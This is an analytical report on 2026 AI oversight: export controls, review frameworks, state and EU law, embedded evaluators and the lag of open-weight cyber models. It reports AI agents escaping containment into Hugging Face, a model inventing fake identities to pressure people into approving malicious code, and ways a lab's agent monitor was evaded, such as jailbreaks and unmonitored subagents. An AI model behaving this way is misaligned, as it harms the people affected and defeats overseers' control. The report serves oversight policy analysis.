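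The two sides had no agreed way to rate the finding. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on new ability, by Anthropic's account, but probably high on ease of discovery, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. A lab and a government could therefore use the same scale and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

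### The legal basis for the order

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Applying one to every foreign national in the world was new.

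*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

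Mayer Brown doubts that these powers reach as far as Commerce took them. Commerce seems to have placed controls on a model itself for the first time, where earlier rules covered only weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered people from all countries, including close allies.

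The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its concern about foreign spies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

### How the order ended

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on July 1, the day after Commerce lifted all the controls.

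By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted more legitimate coding and debugging, so the settlement also burdened ordinary users. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts thought better of the old safeguards than its order implied.

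Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for the testing and to report significant jailbreaks promptly. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's commitments to find and address security risks. No law required these promises, but Anthropic made them under pressure from a binding order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

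### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, rather than under an order. It first released the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued against making it permanent. It expected broader access within weeks and worried that such a process would keep useful tools from developers, businesses, security staff and international partners.

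Altman was right to separate testing from control over the customer list. The government can test a model without knowing who will buy it, whereas control over the list lets officials decide which companies get a powerful tool before their competitors. Labs have the same power when they choose partners for restricted programmes, so the objection also applies to OpenAI. Government control is more worrying in one respect, because it could block a company's access to every lab's models, while a company rejected by one lab can apply to another.

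OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But it announced the delay two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, and it had good reason to expect that refusing would harm the company.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework for voluntary reviews in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished a month later. People briefed on the document told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.

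During a review, the model goes into high-security storage, fewer employees are allowed to use it, and detailed logs record who does. These measures are the framework's most direct protection for the model's weights, but they last only 30 days and come late in development, when a model could already have escaped or been stolen. If the limit on employees covers the lab's own researchers, the review would also slow internal work on the next model.

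The framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. Few Chinese developers would probably join a voluntary American review, so including open models might mainly have burdened US companies. This gives reason to expect little from the framework on open models, but the risks from those models remain.

Secrecy about the test itself is easier to justify. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a published threshold would show foreign governments what the United States considers dangerous. These reasons do not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the list of officials who take part. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right called for publication in September. Stan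 argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the tests while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already handle classified work, so they could check the tests without the tests being published.

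Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order disclaims that purpose, but a lab that declines a review now knows how quickly Commerce can stop its sales. Labs still seem to have some freedom, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the Astra delay.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

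- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

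*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The accord addresses a weakness in the labs' policies, which leave a company's own staff to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. An outside auditor who reports to the board could challenge that decision. But the auditor does not report to the government, and the administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep their promises. The accord also focuses on what models might do, so a company could follow it and still protect its weights poorly against theft.

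### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It can test the models that developers share with it, assess their safeguards and advise other parts of the government.

The US centre for AI safety cannot block a release. The June order does not mention the centre and leaves the decision about covered models to the NSA director. The Commerce Department can stop sales through export controls, as it did in June, but that power belongs to the department, not the centre. In the car industry, by contrast, federal testers crash vehicles, publish the results and set national safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

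CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Anthropic's spring security effort alone used nearly four times that many product engineers. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April, the government hired a director and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is now acting director.

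The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders will find interference hard to detect while the centre is not publishing these reports.

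That month, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He has since formally established it and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. Neither step gives the testing centre power to block releases.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with modest security if it describes that security honestly.

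Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. That part of the law would therefore not cover a spy service secretly copying a model without hurting anyone, although this is one of the main things labs are trying to prevent. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

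New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a bill that sets the same deadline and also requires a yearly outside audit of safeguards, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold*. The audit is the biggest difference from California, where outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own description of its safeguards.

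None of the three requires government approval before a model is released. They affect security capacity mainly indirectly, because a lab that has to describe its defences or show them to an auditor has more reason to fix weaknesses it might otherwise leave for later.

### The European Union

The EU has the broadest standing powers over release. In August 2026, it gained the power to inspect AI models due for release in its market, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The AI Act duties behind these powers had already applied to new general-purpose models for a year, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August.

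The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Securing model weights is therefore a legal duty, but the Act does not tie "adequate" to any level on RAND's scale.

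Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This requirement resembles SL3 more than SL4 or SL5. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system. Unlike California's law, the code requires a report even if no one has been hurt.

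Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. California's maximum is far lower, at $1 million per violation, and a lab might lose more than that by delaying a product for a day.

The EU's leverage still depends on access to its market. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop an American lab from training one in the United States. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A lab that kept its strongest model for internal use might have few obligations under the Act, even though internal models often have the weakest safeguards against misuse.

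### A power to shut models down

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model got out of control and posed a serious threat. A company that failed to act could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

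Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Labs can already switch off a product quickly, as Anthropic showed in June, but when a model escapes, the lab first has to notice. A shutdown order could not have helped in the week before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion. A lab also could not switch off a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The bill would therefore work best alongside good monitoring and weight security. CPO Magazine reports that it would also require closer monitoring, which may be the more useful provision.

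### Whether government control makes models safer

Governments have information that labs lack. Intelligence agencies can see which foreign groups are trying to break into a lab and can check employees against records that private companies may not use. Government testers can also find dangerous behaviour in a company's model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code in an open-source project.

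This expertise can come with a conflict of interest. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. An agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits when software flaws stay open, including flaws that a hospital needs fixed. The NSA director nevertheless decides which models the June order covers.

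Only governments can impose the same rule on every lab in their territory. A shared rule matters because labs tie some of their commitments to what competitors do. If every lab had to meet the same security standard before training a certain kind of model, a careful lab would lose less by complying. An order against one company puts that company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had to take Fable offline while competitors continued to sell models that, by Anthropic's account, could produce everything in Amazon's report.

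That difference in treatment raised suspicions of political motives. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. The evidence for this is mixed. Commerce was responding to a specific report about Fable and lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so a lack of cooperation does not explain why it got an order and OpenAI got a request.

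Published criteria would make such suspicions easier to test. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could list the technical features that make a model subject to export controls, so that every developer knows the threshold. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The secret letter sent late on a Friday met none of those conditions, even if the concern behind it was genuine.

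Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The June order cut off allied governments' staff, foreign companies defending their own networks, and Anthropic employees who might have helped fix the problem. British government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, and an order covering every foreign national would, on its face, stop that work. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the later framework, and in October Conner was still asking whether it prevented labs from sharing models with them. American hospitals and banks use software written in allied countries, so delaying those countries' defenders also leaves Americans exposed.

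A shortage of testers could turn a voluntary review into another limit on release. Suppose the government has 40 testers and a thorough review takes ten of them 30 days. It can review four models at a time. If labs submit ten models in the same month, the last two reviews will finish after 90 days, three times the limit in the order. To finish all ten within 30 days, officials would have to assign four testers to each model instead of ten, and would be more likely to miss something.

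## Outside supervision and the dispute over who decides

Labs judge their own safeguards, and the US government has few staff to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI each hosted a short assessment by outsiders earlier in 2026, and in the autumn both announced wider programmes in which assessors work inside their offices. These assessors see systems and records that the labs do not publish, but they cannot stop a training run or a release. The labs and their critics disagree about who should have that power.

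### Why evaluators work inside the labs

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only when it was finished and close to release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which nobody can examine by prompting a finished model.

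METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists some of the weaknesses METR found. Changing one setting disguised where an agent's traffic came from, and basic jailbreaks defeated the monitor. A bug also left subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day of hearing about it.

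In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, the most serious known containment failure. They planned two days on site at OpenAI and stayed for six. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million message board entries, far too much to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

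Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay at the lab permanently, have the same access as its own risk assessors, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each nuclear power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to admit evaluators to Anthropic and cited bank supervision as a precedent, although bank examiners have legal authority for their work.

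### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Amodei described their job in September as checking that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of models and their training processes.

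Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions. Amodei proposed limiting these to material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, so Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked a report completely. It had that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing.

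For METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

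Anthropic's reason is fair, since research ideas are worth stealing and fit into a short report. But readers have to take much on trust. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, rather than its best estimate of about two. Progress that used to take a year would take about nine months at the low figure and four at the high one. A six-month security upgrade started at the same time would be finished before that progress in the first case but after it in the second, and outsiders cannot see the evidence that might narrow the range.

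### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms of publication |
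|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; a later test of its monitoring is planned | Independent publication; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
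| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no records might never reach the public in useful detail.

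OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

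Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the limits of the pilot, which lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The public knows least about internal models and, if the employees who spoke to Mills are right, has most reason to worry about them. However, the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI from the board of its parent foundation.

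Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give software makers this time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about a model's character, because publishing it helps attackers little and may be what gets the problem fixed.

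Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. Its work may be valuable for safety, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and the work is closer to consulting than to supervision. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Whether anyone examines weight security

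None of the published remits covers protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. At Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. METR's access there may be broad enough for it to ask about weight security, but Anthropic has not announced a review of it.

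Charnock and colleagues treat weight security as a later extension of embedded assessment, but they want evaluators to start now on the related controls that limit what a lab's own AI agents can reach. Evaluators would have a capable model try to escape from a working sandbox, check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power they were not given, and measure how long an escape goes unnoticed. Some of these tests would also reveal weaknesses that a thief could use. No one is known to have tried these tests as part of an embedded assessment, and labs may hesitate to show outsiders the exact layout of their defences.

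The present evaluators were also not chosen to assess security. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in what models can do and how they behave. Judging whether a lab could stop a spy service requires people who can break into networks, inspect hardware and investigate staff. Accenture has a large cybersecurity business and could probably supply some of them, but the work it has announced at Anthropic does not require them.

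METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and brought in consultants. Evaluators who know a lab's secrets are another target for spies, which is a good reason to have them work on the lab's premises and devices, where the lab can log what they open and keep copies from leaving.

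For a small first check of weight security, evaluators could compare the list of people with standing access against the lab's public statements, then have professional intruders try to smuggle out a dummy file the size of a model. The published report could name the class of attacker the lab withstood without describing how it did so. If the intruders failed over a few weeks, that would be decent evidence that the lab meets SL3 but little evidence that it meets SL5, since no evaluator can imitate a thousand people working for years.

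### Supervision that a lab can end

Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that voluntary supervision does not work when a lot of money is involved. He points out that bank supervisors are present because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He compares Amodei's plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

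Pay is part of Karpf's argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much as its staff, the money will most likely come from the lab's investors.

METR's record addresses some of these concerns. It took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, only free use of the models, and it told readers at the top of the report how much Anthropic had removed. The March pilot found real flaws, but they were easy to fix and Anthropic had good reason to want them fixed. A finding that would make the company give up a major release would be a much harder test, and no embedded evaluator is publicly known to have delivered such a finding.

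The sums involved are about to grow. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the success of the products it will assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest mandatory conflict-of-interest disclosure and waiting periods before evaluators may join a lab they have assessed. A levy on all labs, distributed by a public body, would address the source of the money more directly.

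### Amodei's proposed legislation

Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough. In November, he outlined a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Government testers could block a model that failed. If safeguards fall behind, he would rather halt training until they exist than cap computing power.

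Amodei argues for slowing down for two reasons. AI has been helping to build its successors since about the summer, so progress could move faster than the work of controlling it. The Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents will do. He fears that within six to twelve months of September, a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

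There is a good argument for tying a halt to safeguards rather than to a cap on computing power. A cap becomes less strict as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a lab can get eight times as much out of the same allowance after two years. A cap also treats a lab with excellent security the same as one with none. The weakness of Amodei's condition is that somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, whereas anyone with access to the records can add up computing power.

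Critics say the law is written for the companies that already lead. Karpf argues that Amodei consistently favours rules that give Anthropic a comparative advantage, such as making competitors adopt the tests and audits it already performs. Stan made a related complaint about the government's unpublished review framework. A cost of $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, is about 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but all the revenue of a company with $200 million. Lawmakers can limit this burden by applying the duties only to developers of the most capable models, as state laws already do with the largest ones. That protects small companies, but not a newcomer that is about to catch up with the leaders.

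Karpf objects more deeply to who is proposing the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive called for slowing it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei answers that a leading company can pull others towards better practice, because competitors copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic has since made a sacrifice by moving its next pretraining run to January, which counts in Amodei's favour, though a company that sets its own delay can also end it. Karpf would rather regulators enforced existing law. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

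### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men want labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

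Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the perplexity over N tokens is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

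Perplexity has advantages for planning security. A lab can measure it easily throughout pretraining, long before the model can be tested on hacking, and perplexity tends to fall smoothly as labs add computing power. With a limit based on perplexity, a lab could learn months ahead that it will need a new building or a stronger access system. OpenAI got no such notice from tests of dangerous abilities with Astra.

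Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other labs do not have, so a common limit would need a common text that nobody could train on. A lab could also stay above the limit by making its model slightly worse at that kind of text, with little effect on its other abilities.

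Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning (RL). RL can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab at the limit would put its spare computing power into RL. RL is also much harder to contain than pretraining, so a badly chosen limit could slow pretraining while speeding up the more dangerous stage.

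This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against using it as an alarm alongside tests of hacking and other dangerous abilities, which could catch what it misses.

### Those who would stop training

Mills reported that some employees at both labs want to stop training new models altogether. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, had already called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available. He argues that today's models are good enough to learn from, so extra time would now be useful.

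In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people discuss verifying and auditing safety as if the science were further along than it is. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on them. Cotra concludes only that the evidence should be public so that others can debate it. Those who want to halt training can use the same point to argue that if nobody can tell whether the safeguards work, a rule to halt training until they do already requires a halt, and any restart date is a guess.

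Amodei replies that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That means stopping has risks too, and large ones if only careful labs stop, but it does not make the guess safe. To enforce a stop, rival governments would have to agree to it, and inspectors would have to be able to confirm that no one was training in secret. People who want to stop and people who want to slow down therefore both need much better inspection than now exists.

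### Four questions for each proposal

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to stop a lab | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators alone | The lab | What evaluators find inside it | None | The lab's board and owners |
| Amodei's legislation | The government | Risk assessments, tests, audits and evaluators' reports | Can block a model | Legislators and courts |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Labs, by agreement | Perplexity and proof of safeguards | Whatever the labs agree | Mainly one another |
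| Karpf's enforcement of the law | Regulators and courts | Harm done and rules broken | Fines and liability | Elected governments |
| A stop to training | Governments, or labs acting together | The lack of any proof of control | Complete | Whoever made the agreement |

An agreement among labs is quick to make, since it needs no new law and the people writing it understand the models. But rivals that jointly limit their products may break competition law. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. An agreement would also be weakest when a lab was most tempted to leave it, a problem the White House accord shares.

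Liability works well when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, as when an agent deletes a customer's files. It works badly for stolen weights, because the theft may stay secret for years and the damage could exceed anything the lab could pay. Someone has to be able to act before that harm occurs, which favours a law like Amodei's over Karpf's remedy.

Whoever holds the power to block a model will need staff who can judge the evidence. The federal testing centre's small budget could hire few of them at the salaries labs pay. A legal power to stop a lab would mean little if the government had to rely on that lab's advice about when to use it.

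## How much time holding a model back buys

Restricted access to a cyber-capable model gives defenders a head start, which ends when someone releases a comparable model without controls. Usually this is an open-weight model. How useful the head start is depends on two periods, both counted from the day defenders get access:

time to spare = T − D

T is the time until a comparable model is available without controls. D is the time defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. If T is shorter than D, attackers have the comparable model for a period of D − T while the flaw is still open.

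### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

The best evidence about T comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, it identified the closed model that each leading open-weight model matched and counted the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two kinds of test.

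One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as taking compiled programs apart or breaking into websites. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from what a technically minded novice could do to what requires ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of February, so the lag was four months.

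The other kind of test used simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long task, rather than because it cannot hack. The networks had no defenders, so the results don't show what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

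The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would also match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on new networks with stronger security. Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they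 suggest that the two are similarly capable.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on this index in October 2026, and closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

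Anthropic's researchers implied a shorter lag for the same model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had been in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two estimates differ partly because an index averages many tests, while Fasano and colleagues looked for one skill. Having that skill does not make GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview overall.

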